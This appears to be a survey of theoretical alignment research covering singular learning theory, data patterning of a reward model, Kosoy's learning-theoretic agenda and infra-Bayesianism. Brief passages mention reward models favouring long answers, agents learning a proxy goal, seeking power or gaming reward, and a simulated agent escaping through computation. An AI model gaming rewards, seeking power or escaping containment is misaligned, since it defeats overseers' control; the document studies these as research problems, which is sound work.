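Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of this network throughout training and used the curve to divide its development into five stages. According to Timaeus, the LLC can reveal boundaries between stages that are invisible in the loss, and the stages correspond to patterns in the data. The network learns early which tokens tend to follow one another. Later it learns induction, which means continuing a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If "the cat" has appeared once and "the" comes up again, the network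 predicts "cat". It does this with what researchers call the induction circuit, in which heads in the first layer record which token came before each token, and heads in the second use this information to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it.

The same group then restricted the LLC to the weights of a single attention head, or to one type of data. With these refined estimates, they could tell the heads apart as they took on different roles, such as induction and bracket matching, and as some specialized in code and others in ordinary language.

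Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that had to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. Networks trained on only a few tasks memorized them, while those trained on many learned ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks first learned the general method and later switched to memorizing. The LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks, which fits the trade-off in the free energy formula. However, the formula describes what happens as the dataset grows, whereas Carroll and colleagues observed what happens as training continues. It is still a conjecture that longer training can stand in for a larger dataset.

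*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott and colleagues, extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the amount by which an agent's policy does worse than the best one, replaces the loss. They proved that a generalized posterior over policies concentrates according to the LLC of the regret function, and they predicted that training would progress from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Agents in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, developed as predicted. Regret fell in sharp steps while the LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

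### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a network, or one for each part. To find out which data a part responds to, Baker and colleagues (2025) borrowed susceptibility from physics, where it measures, for example, how much a material's magnetization changes when the surrounding magnetic field does. In a neural network, it measures how much a part responds to a slight change in the training data.

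Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the extra loss that results from varying the weights of one attention head while the others stay fixed. Let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over weight settings near the trained ones, weighted by the local posterior. Now shift a small fraction h of the training distribution onto a single example z. The susceptibility is the resulting rate of change in the average, divided by the constant nβ, and it equals a covariance:

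χ_z = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L],

where ℓ_z is the loss on the example and L the average loss on all the data.

The covariance appears because giving z more weight lowers the posterior probability of settings that do worse on z than on the data as a whole. Suppose there are only two nearby settings, equally probable. The first has φ = 1 and does 0.1 better on z than on the data as a whole. The second has φ = 3 and does 0.1 worse. The covariance is 0.1, so the susceptibility is −0.1, and more weight on z lowers the average of φ. Computing this number doesn't require changing the data and retraining. The SGLD sampler that estimates the LLC also supplies the samples for the covariance.

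A similar quantity in statistics, the influence function, estimates how one training example affects a model's predictions. The classical method requires inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is impossible at a degenerate solution. Kreer and colleagues used posterior covariances instead, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) equates the susceptibility of a single example with this Bayesian influence function.

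In the small language model, each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. One common direction accounts for 95.75 percent of the variance. The second accounts for only 2.24 percent but is easier to interpret. It contrasts induction patterns with word endings in the data, and the induction circuit with the other heads in the network. Baker and colleagues thus recovered a known circuit from the network's response to its data.

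*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of these matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts. This overlap is good evidence that the clusters are not an artifact of the sampler. The other half could be structure that autoencoders miss, or clusters that mean less than they seem to.

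Susceptibilities also work outside language. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids in which a chain of occupied squares always connects the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities indicated that the network would learn this rule more easily from sparsely filled grids. Networks retrained on a sparser mix did learn it faster, and those on a denser mix learned it more slowly. In a second network, which learned to simulate colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network began to handle collisions.

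### From a desired change to new training data

Patterning reverses the measurement. Instead of asking how a change in the data would affect the network, it starts from a desired effect and calculates the data. Wang and Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning*, and it has five steps:

1. Choose the quantities φ₁, …, φ_k that describe what should change, and sample weight settings near a trained network.
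2. Calculate the susceptibility of every quantity to every training example. This gives a matrix χ with one row for each quantity and one column for each example.
3. Write the desired change in the averages as a list of numbers, dμ.
4. Solve dμ = χ dh for the change in the data, dh. There are usually far more examples than quantities, so many solutions exist. The pseudo-inverse χ†, a generalization of the ordinary inverse, picks the smallest: dh = χ† dμ.
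5. Reweight or rebuild the training set accordingly, train a new network on it, and test whether the change has occurred.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit. They multiplied the loss on tokens strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and higher weights made them form sooner. Networks trained with the normal weight of 1 typically had one induction head, whereas those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. A weight of 0 also affected how the networks responded to numbers and to the parts and endings of words. Someone who already knew about induction might have suppressed it by filtering out repeated phrases, so the experiment mainly confirms that the method identifies the right data.

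In their second experiment, a harder test, a transformer had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly formed, and two rules fitted all the training data. The Nested rule requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The Equal-Count rule only requires equal numbers of each. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which Wang and Murfet left out of the training data and used as a test. Both rules achieve zero training loss, so according to SLT the choice between them depends on the LLC.

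Promoting Nested means lowering its LLC and raising Equal-Count's. Suppose that extra weight on example A raises only Equal-Count's LLC, and extra weight on example B raises only Nested's. One would then add weight to A and remove it from B. With thousands of examples, the best change is roughly proportional to the difference between the two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet measured this difference on 1,024 strings, using three networks that had learned each rule. The strings hardest for Nested were typically correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". In the strings hardest for Equal-Count, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

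They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. With the original data, the average accuracy on the test strings was 0.310, where 1 corresponds to Nested and 0 to Equal-Count. Extra almost-nested strings reduced it to 0.004, and every network learned Equal-Count. Extra almost-equal strings increased it to 0.497. They were supposed to do this by raising the LLC of Equal-Count, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and Nested's by more. Wang and Murfet suggested that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation, which seems plausible since they had removed 67,100 of the 100,000 incorrect strings to make room.

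This is the strongest evidence so far that the theory can predict which of two algorithms gradient descent will find. But to use the method, Wang and Murfet already needed examples of networks that used each algorithm and a test to tell them apart. The measurements also take a lot of computation, about 500 times as much as training the network in the induction experiment.

### Patterning a reward model

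Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a practical problem in a model with 9 billion parameters. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, which has learned from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers, because people often preferred such answers in the training pairs.

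The team trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs and tested it on the benchmark RM-Bench. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer is longer or more formatted, in the Normal comparisons the two answers match in style, and in the Hard comparisons the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. The model got 87.6 percent of the Easy comparisons right and 42.4 percent of the Hard ones.

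Their φs were the losses at the three levels. The target, (2, −1, −2), called for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Each training pair received the weight 1 + α(χ†dμ)_j, where α sets the strength of the intervention. For the 5.3 percent of pairs whose weight came out negative, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. A second target set separate goals for five subject categories at each level, which makes fifteen in all. These are the average accuracies over five training runs, in percent, with a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, as a check:

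| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three goals | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen goals | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three goals, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The reward model relied less on style, but it didn't become a better judge of content, as the Normal column shows. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions but hardly moved on code. On harmless requests that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points and the bias reversed.

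Wang and colleagues traced much of this failure to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had sharply reduced the weights of these pairs. When the team set the weights back to 1 and retrained, the fall was only 13.3 points. Patterning therefore has an advantage over methods that adjust a model directly, because researchers can find the data behind a side effect.

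The result supports the theory less strongly than the parentheses experiment does. The same benchmark defined the target and measured success, and the team had consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target. The intervention was also so strong that the predicted shifts were about as large as the losses, far outside the range where a linear formula is reliable. Wang and colleagues said that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. Because the φs were benchmark losses, the experiment shows that behavior changed but not what changed inside the network. A competing method, SteerRM, suppresses features associated with formatting and needs no retraining. With a different reward model, it gained up to 13.2 points on Hard comparisons, against 14.2 here. Computing the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's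 B200 chips.

### How far the measurements have scaled

In early 2025 Timaeus announced that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that a few hundred samples were often enough for consistent results. This holds up as a claim about engineering. Researchers have since applied the LLC and related measurements to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for their 9-billion-parameter reward model. They also improved a 27-billion-parameter model, but with weights calculated on the smaller one. Timaeus had hoped to reach tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions, during 2025.

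Consistent results may still be wrong. The comparisons with exact values of λ covered only deep linear networks. For language models, researchers mainly check whether the measurements agree with something else they know about the network.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out such a check in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used Pythia-1B on a task that required it to supply the right closing bracket. They first located the relevant circuit without SLT, by switching off parts of the network and observing the effect. The circuit consisted of 26 of the model's 144 components. They then tested whether the components that mattered most were also those whose weights the data constrained most tightly, as SLT would suggest.

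Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighborhood of the trained network. A spring stiff enough to prevent this outweighed the loss, so the samples reflected little besides the spring. They therefore accepted only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged.

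With this restriction, ranking the fully trained model's components by their LLC estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings). On brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. Ji and colleagues also examined 154 checkpoints from training. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance (median 0.51), but almost equally with changes in the importance of a typical component (0.50), so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC measures, was more specific to each component but hardly followed the growth of the bracket circuit (a correlation of 0.09).

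Almost everything the restricted estimates measured was ordinary curvature. At one representative setting, the next term in the expansion of the loss contributed 0.032 percent. A direction with no curvature is still degenerate, so the LLC does measure something here, but researchers could have obtained nearly the same number without singular theory. Ji and colleagues tested only one model on one artificial task, but their results cast doubt on the usual interpretation of LLC estimates in large language models as descriptions of the local loss landscape. The results don't undo the retraining experiments, whose success depends on how the new networks behave.

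### The argument from data to behavior

The case for this work as alignment research rests on what Timaeus calls the S4 correspondence, a chain that links four kinds of structure. Patterns in the training data and the network's architecture determine the shape of the loss landscape. The landscape and the training method determine the path of learning. That path determines which algorithms the network learns, and these determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers already align models largely by choosing data, for example by training on human preferences. If researchers understood the chain, they could choose data for its effect on the network's internal algorithms, rather than hope that good behavior in training carries over to new situations.

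The data shape the landscape by definition, since the loss is an average over the data. Kosoy asked for a closer look at the next link, which includes a step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. *Patterning* acknowledges that this step is still a hypothesis. The parentheses experiment supports that hypothesis, but only in small networks and for a choice between two solutions.

The link from geometry to algorithms depends on another hypothesis, which Murfet and Troiani call structural Bayesianism. It holds that a network's internal structure leaves traces in the local posterior. The induction circuit and the token clusters are evidence for this. But a change in geometry isn't enough to identify the computation behind it, and in each successful case researchers had some independent way to tell what the network was computing.

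The last link matters most for safety and has the least evidence behind it. Wang and Murfet illustrate it with an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is often in the corner during training. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese", and according to Elliott and colleagues' theory, a posterior can prefer the simpler policy even though it earns less reward. Patterning might help by adding data that make the unwanted policy more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the same approach could discourage a model from seeking power or gaming its reward, but they stress that these applications are prospective. For parentheses, they were able to train networks with each algorithm and measure both. Doing the same for a goal such as seeking power would require a reliable way to recognize it inside a model, and much of alignment research is an attempt to find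 one.

### What depends on transformers and on gradient descent

Some findings apply only to transformers, because induction heads, their order of appearance and the roles of individual heads all depend on attention. The token clusters and the five stages come from particular language models, though other types of network might learn similar patterns from the same text.

The definition of a susceptibility is much more general, requiring only a model with adjustable parameters, a loss that is an average over examples, and a posterior around the trained solution. The theorem on reinforcement learning is about policies and regret, so it could apply to an agent with a very different design if its policy also depends on continuous parameters. In practice, the measurements also need gradients for SGLD.

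The retraining results depend more strongly on gradient descent, because patterning calculates how a posterior would respond to new data and then relies on gradient descent to respond similarly. A training method that moved through parameter space differently would need its own experiments, even if the susceptibilities stayed the same, and a method without parameters would have no susceptibilities to measure.

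Wang and colleagues also found that results can lose much of their value without any change of paradigm. The data weights they calculated on Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta transformer similar in size to Gemma 2 9B.

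## The learning-theoretic agenda: a theory of agents with deep learning as one route

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) seeks a theory of learning agents in general, not primarily of neural networks. She defines an agent as any system that learns a sophisticated model of its surroundings and uses it to plan toward its goals. This includes humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. She leads this work at a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). A theory of deep learning would help with one part of the program, but it is only one of several possible ways to complete that part.

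### Proofs that rest on stated assumptions

Cryptographers usually argue that a code is secure by proving that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem nobody has yet solved. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) hopes for a similar argument about AI, either a proof that a particular design is aligned within a mathematical model or at least a precise conjecture with strong support. A proof would reduce the problem to checking the model's assumptions, some of which might concern physics or human psychology. If those assumptions were false, the real system could still be unsafe, just as a provably secure protocol cannot protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

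Kosoy doesn't think experiments can replace such a theory, because a measured trend may break down without warning. In a December 2023 interview with Petillo, she said that theorists and experimenters should work together, but acknowledged that her own research, unlike singular learning theory, had little contact with experiments.

Her candidate for an alignment proof is a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would pick out the agents it contains, identify the user among them, and infer the user's goals from the user's policy, meaning how the user would act in every possible situation. The AI would then choose whatever best serves those goals on average over the hypotheses. The protocol is still informal, and Kosoy considers the case for a general theory of agents much stronger than the case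 for this application.

### What AIXI leaves out

The LTA takes AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as its starting point. A policy π receives the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, V_μ(π) is the reward that the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI is the policy with the highest score.

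No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs it considers never finish and no general method can identify them all. Limiting the programs' running time does not solve the problem. Hirahara and Nanashima constructed a universal predictor that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), but only on the assumption that a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute on average. If that assumption were true, the functions that cryptography depends on, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, would not exist.

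Efficient algorithms exist for small Markov decision processes (MDPs), which describe the world as a list of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy considers the MDPs that these algorithms can handle too limited to describe the real world, and the algorithms' priors usually don't favor simple hypotheses.

AIXI is also optimal only on average, whereas learning theorists usually want a limit on an agent's regret in every environment of some class. Humans can write software and design rockets even though evolution selected them for gathering berries and escaping lions, and Kosoy takes this as a hint that such guarantees are possible.

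Traps, or changes the agent can never undo, rule out the usual guarantee. Suppose in one world action A brings a reward of 1 at every later step and action B brings nothing forever, while in another world the reverse holds. An agent that chooses A with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)T after T steps in the first world and pT in the second, so it loses at least T/2 in one of them. More data doesn't help, because the agent can learn which world it is in only by making the irreversible choice. Traps also make it computationally intractable to approximate the policy that is best on average, even with a few simple hypotheses.

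AIXI also relies on the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which readers often mistake for the whole of the LTA, removes this assumption.

AIXI also values only what it observes. A person who wants fewer people to suffer from malaria cares about people they will never meet. One could give an agent this goal by having it estimate the number of sufferers from its observations and minimize the estimate. But the estimate averages over many possible universes, so a guarantee about the estimate is not a guarantee about the number of sufferers in the actual universe. Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology.

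Finally, AIXI treats its own viewpoint as special. It judges a hypothesis by the length of a program that generates its own observations. Physicists judge a theory by its equations for particles and fields, not by equations for the colors at each point of somebody's retina. Two AIXI agents with formally identical priors therefore hold different beliefs, because each agent's prior is about its own observations. This matters for Physicalist Superimitation, which works only if the AI and its user draw similar conclusions from shared evidence.

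### Measuring how agentic a policy is

A theory of agents should also help people recognize agents. The score Υ measures success at one fixed goal, so it cannot be used to identify the goal of an unfamiliar system. A naive search for that goal has a trivial answer, because every policy is perfect at the goal of behaving exactly as it does.

Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) charges for contrived goals. For any utility function U (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) and any simplicity prior M, find the shortest program for a policy that does at least as well as π. Subtract the number of bits needed to describe U and M. The agency of π is the largest difference that any choice of U and M gives:

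g(π) = max over U, M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by U and M.

As an invented example, suppose a policy pursues a goal that takes 500 bits to describe together with the prior, and no program shorter than 10,000 bits does as well at that goal. The policy's agency is then at least 9,500. For an arbitrary table of 10,000 random responses, the only goal that fits may be "follow this table". Stating that goal takes about as many bits as stating the table itself, so the table's agency is close to zero.

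A policy's agency can exceed the length of its shortest program by at most a constant. This is a weakness, because a short program that searches exhaustively for the best action might be a formidable agent and still score low. Kosoy intends to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes computing resources into account. She also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function up to unimportant differences. The conjecture was false as stated, but she thinks other versions might be true. Her protocol needs some result of this kind because it has to infer the user's goals from the user's policy.

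### A simple world that takes a million guesses to learn

Removing the traps doesn't guarantee fast learning. In Kosoy's example, an agent types an n-bit password into a terminal, one bit per step. If the password is wrong, the terminal clears and the agent starts again. Once the agent enters the right password, it earns a reward of 1 at every step until it chooses to restart.

With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, and an agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million steps. But the environment looks easy by the standards a theorist would naturally apply. Its description consists of a few fixed rules and 20 bits for the password. Its diameter, the longest expected time an agent needs to get from one state to another if it knows the environment, is below 40 steps.

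A regret bound that grows only as a power of the description length K and the diameter D, and more slowly than the number of steps T, cannot hold for every password length n. Suppose the bound were √(KDT), with 100 bits for K and 40 steps for D. Over a million steps it would allow a regret of about 63,000. In that time the agent can try only 50,000 passwords, so it has less than a 5 percent chance of finding the right one, and its expected regret is about 976,000. Other bounds of this form also fail when the password is long enough, because lengthening it to 40 bits adds 20 bits to K and roughly doubles D but multiplies the number of passwords by more than a million.

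The password is slow to learn because it is random, so no pattern in the environment reveals it. Kosoy proposes separating an environment's structure from its random details. An existing tool for this, called sophistication, splits a nearly shortest description of an object into a program and an input, and counts only the program as structure. In the password game, the program would contain the rules, with the password as its input. A regret bound could then require fast learning of the structure while making allowance for the random details. Kosoy has outlined such bounds but left proving them as a research problem.

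### The search for a frugal universal prior

Much of the LTA depends on finding what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior, a replacement for AIXI's prior that a real computer could use. It should favor simple hypotheses and be rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. A computer should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time. If there are no traps, the computer should also be able to learn which hypothesis is right, with a good regret bound.

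These requirements are in tension. A world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10^100 states, far too many for an algorithm that learns about each state separately. If the objects don't affect one another, 100 tables with ten rows each are enough. Real objects interact, but the world still seems to consist of parts, and processes on different scales of space and time are often nearly independent. Kosoy is therefore looking for a compositional language, one that builds complex hypotheses from simple parts in a way that algorithms can exploit.

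Her 2023 overview lists three candidates, none of them a finished solution. Compositional polytope-MDPs combine processes that don't interact and arrange others in a hierarchy of time scales. Computing the best policy from the description takes only polynomial time, but regret bounds for learning these models had not yet been proved. String machines build automata from diagrams, and infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with probability.

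*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) is a preliminary step. It studies a learner that may give several answers at once and is right if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis permits them all. For any class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or N, up to logarithmic factors. This result classifies what is learnable but provides no efficient algorithm for a compositional language.

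### Provably good predictions of repetitive sequences

Efficient algorithms came in 2026 for sequence prediction, a much simpler task than acting in the world. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looked for a predictor that is fast, makes a provably limited number of mistakes, and becomes nearly perfect on rich classes of deterministic sequences. Existing methods tend to lack one of these three properties. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, and deep learning works very well in practice but lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes.

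Kosoy measured a sequence's complexity by how much it repeats itself. One such measure is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a set of rules that builds the sequence by joining shorter pieces. Her predictor uses a closely related measure from LZ77, an old method of data compression:

1. Cut the sequence seen so far into pieces, reading from the left. Each piece is either a symbol that has not appeared before or the longest stretch that also began somewhere earlier.
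2. Take the last piece, which the next symbols may extend, and find every earlier place where it occurred.
3. Let each of these places vote for the symbol that followed it there, and predict the symbol with the most votes.
4. When the true symbol arrives, keep the places that voted for it. If there are none, begin a new piece.

The limit on mistakes has a short proof. When a prediction is wrong, the true symbol had at most half the votes, so at least half the voters drop out. Each piece begins with fewer than n voters, where n is the length of the whole sequence, so the predictor can make at most log₂ n mistakes in that piece, plus one on its first symbol. For m pieces, the total is at most m(1 + log₂ n).

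The Fibonacci word, for example, is built in stages. The first two are 0 and 01, and each later stage joins the previous two, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but its first million symbols fall into only 29 pieces, so the predictor makes at most about 600 mistakes on them, or 0.06 percent. It stores only the pieces, so its memory stays small.

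The first paper covers repeated blocks of neighboring symbols, and two sequels cover other kinds of pattern. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extends the method to repetitions among symbols at regular intervals, such as every third one. Its predictor runs in polynomial time and has a similar limit on mistakes, but Kosoy found no useful limit on its memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) allows fewer kinds of pattern and so recovers the small memory and a running time nearly proportional to the length of a highly structured sequence. Kosoy doesn't know whether this trade-off between efficiency and expressiveness is unavoidable.

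These are the first results of the LTA to combine a fairly rich compositional language with a practical algorithm, but they are still far from a frugal universal prior. The predictors take no actions and have no goals. Their guarantees are also of little use for noisy data. A million random bits split into roughly 50,000 pieces, for which the formula allows more than a million mistakes and so guarantees nothing. Kosoy plans to extend the method to random processes and then to agents that seek reward.

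### Agents that experiment on computations

To deal with traps, Kosoy proposes a metacognitive agent. This agent can run programs and observe their output as well as act in the world, and it forms beliefs about computations the same way it forms beliefs about its surroundings. Running a program is usually harmless, so the agent can experiment with programs even if the outside world is full of traps. If it survives long enough, it can learn which computations help it plan, and then use them to approximate the best policy. It might also learn to improve its own learning algorithm.

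The idea resembles logical induction, Garrabrant's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs only in the limit, with no useful guarantee of how fast they improve, whereas Kosoy wants guarantees about how well the agent achieves its goals and how quickly it learns. She assumes that computation is harmless, but a program might exploit a flaw in the hardware or simulate a dangerous agent that then escapes. CORAL lists metacognitive agents among its main subjects, but when Kosoy reviewed the agenda's progress after 2023, she wrote that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

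### Where neural networks come in

In 2023 Kosoy called it plausible that transformers and other deep learning methods already learn with a frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of their inductive bias would be another way to find that prior. But she gave this research low priority, partly because it already got a lot of academic attention and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable. She wrote that researchers who did take it up should be prepared to keep their results to themselves.

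The link depends on a hypothesis about the world. Kosoy suspects that real tasks are learnable because they have compositional structure. Theorists have proved that neural networks can represent some functions that no efficient method, including gradient descent, can learn. Since networks learn so many real tasks, those tasks must share some property that makes them learnable. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, independently argue that deep networks succeed because they exploit compositional structure in the functions they learn. The idea goes back at least to 2017 and is not a consensus, according to *Wait, you mean many people don't already see things this way?*. Even if it is right, the relevant structure may differ from the repetitions in Kosoy's sequences.

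Her later statements make the connection to deep learning more explicit without reversing her priorities. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for CORAL, Kosoy wrote that compositional learning theory may explain how deep learning generalizes or lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees. In 2026 she repeated both possibilities and described the second, more ambitious one as a practical way to build AI that bypasses deep learning. The theorems in her sequence papers are about algorithms other than deep learning.

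Kosoy gave Petillo several reasons for this choice. Nobody knows whether today's algorithms will lead to AGI. A theory meant to help an AI learn human values has to describe humans too, and humans are not transformers. She also thinks that the question of what it means for a system to be aligned doesn't depend on the algorithm, so a theory of one algorithm would be the wrong way to answer it. These reasons justify a general theory even for someone who expects neural networks to remain dominant, but they don't show that such a theory will be specific enough to use on a network.

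Kosoy described three ways in which the theory of agents might be useful. Researchers could join it to a future theory of deep learning and prove things about trained networks. They could use it to design new algorithms they understand from the start. Or they could reason by analogy, as the designers of deep Q-learning, a method for training networks by reward, did when they modeled it on a simpler algorithm with a mathematical theory. If deep learning remains the paradigm, only a joint theory would give proofs about the AI that people actually use, and it requires the research that Kosoy gives low priority.

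Her two reasons for leaving that research to others have also become weaker. Academics do work on deep learning theory, but *Quick Paper Review* describes pessimism about it among AI developers, academics and nearly all independent safety researchers. The worry about capabilities applies at least as much to CORAL's own aims, because an algorithm that competes with deep learning and has better guarantees would itself advance capabilities. Kosoy granted in 2023 that the concern might extend to other parts of the LTA.

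Another objection is that the agenda may take too long. In 2023 she expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, later than many of her colleagues did, and most of the agenda's work still lay ahead. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, the theory may not be ready for it, whatever kind of AI it is.

An experiment on neural networks could test part of the connection much sooner. If Kosoy's complexity measures capture what networks learn easily, a transformer should make fewer mistakes on sequences with short straight-line programs than on sequences of the same length that need larger programs, even when simpler statistics such as symbol frequency are the same. Kosoy thinks the general hypothesis is testable in principle. A positive result would prove nothing about a network's safety, but it would give the LTA its first measured link to deep learning.

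## Infra-Bayesianism: deciding well when every available model is wrong

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their environment exactly. Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel as part of the learning-theoretic agenda. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions to represent what it cannot predict, and it judges each action by the worst case over that set. A 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP presents the theory as an answer to two problems: the true environment may not be among those the agent can consider, and the environment may be able to simulate the agent and base its response on what the agent would do.

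### Confidently wrong

An agent faces nonrealizability when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives this as the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20 percent of the time or 70 percent of the time, and finds them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the posterior odds in favor of 70 percent are

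(0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰ / (0.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1.

The agent will now pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, losing 10 cents on average each time. More tosses only make it more certain. The posterior correctly favors the less inaccurate hypothesis, but nothing in it indicates that both are wrong.

A longer list of hypotheses solves the problem for a coin, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this doesn't work for the physical world. An exact description would need an astronomical number of states, and the world's computational complexity far exceeds that of any agent inside it.

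### Sets of distributions and the worst case

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the alternative with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on either color less when the ball comes from the second urn. No single prior can justify this if the value of a bet is its expected payout, because the probabilities of red and black must sum to one for each urn.

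A credal set can justify it. This is a closed, convex set Ψ of probability distributions, where "convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members. The lower expectation of a payoff f is its expected value under the least favorable member:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 with probability p, and it knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The bet's lower expectation is 0.3, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes the sure 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over p. With a uniform prior, the bet is worth 0.5 and the agent accepts it. With any prior whose average is below 0.4, it declines. If p turns out to be 0.6, the infra-Bayesian agent has given up 0.2 in expectation. In return, it has a guarantee that doesn't depend on choosing the right prior.

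The answer changes if the agent can also bet on the opposite outcome. That bet is also worth only 0.3, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets wins with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore prefers tossing the coin to the sure 0.4. A Bayesian never needs to randomize, because some action always does at least as well on average.

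Such an agent need not be paralyzed by the fact that almost anything could go wrong at any moment, because it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent has an ordinary prior over them. If it gives half its belief to a hypothesis with p between 0.3 and 0.7 and half to one with p between 0.6 and 0.8, the bet is worth ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45, and the agent accepts it. It can also learn from experience which hypothesis holds, so it can become confident in one that puts a low upper limit on the chance of sudden disaster.

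### Why an update has to remember the other branches

An agent can reverse a decision for no good reason if it learns in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in its credal set. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ticket pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red or yellow, and another pays 1 if it is black or yellow. Before the draw, the red-or-yellow ticket's lower expectation is 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls, while the black-or-yellow ticket's expected value is 2/3 whatever the proportions.

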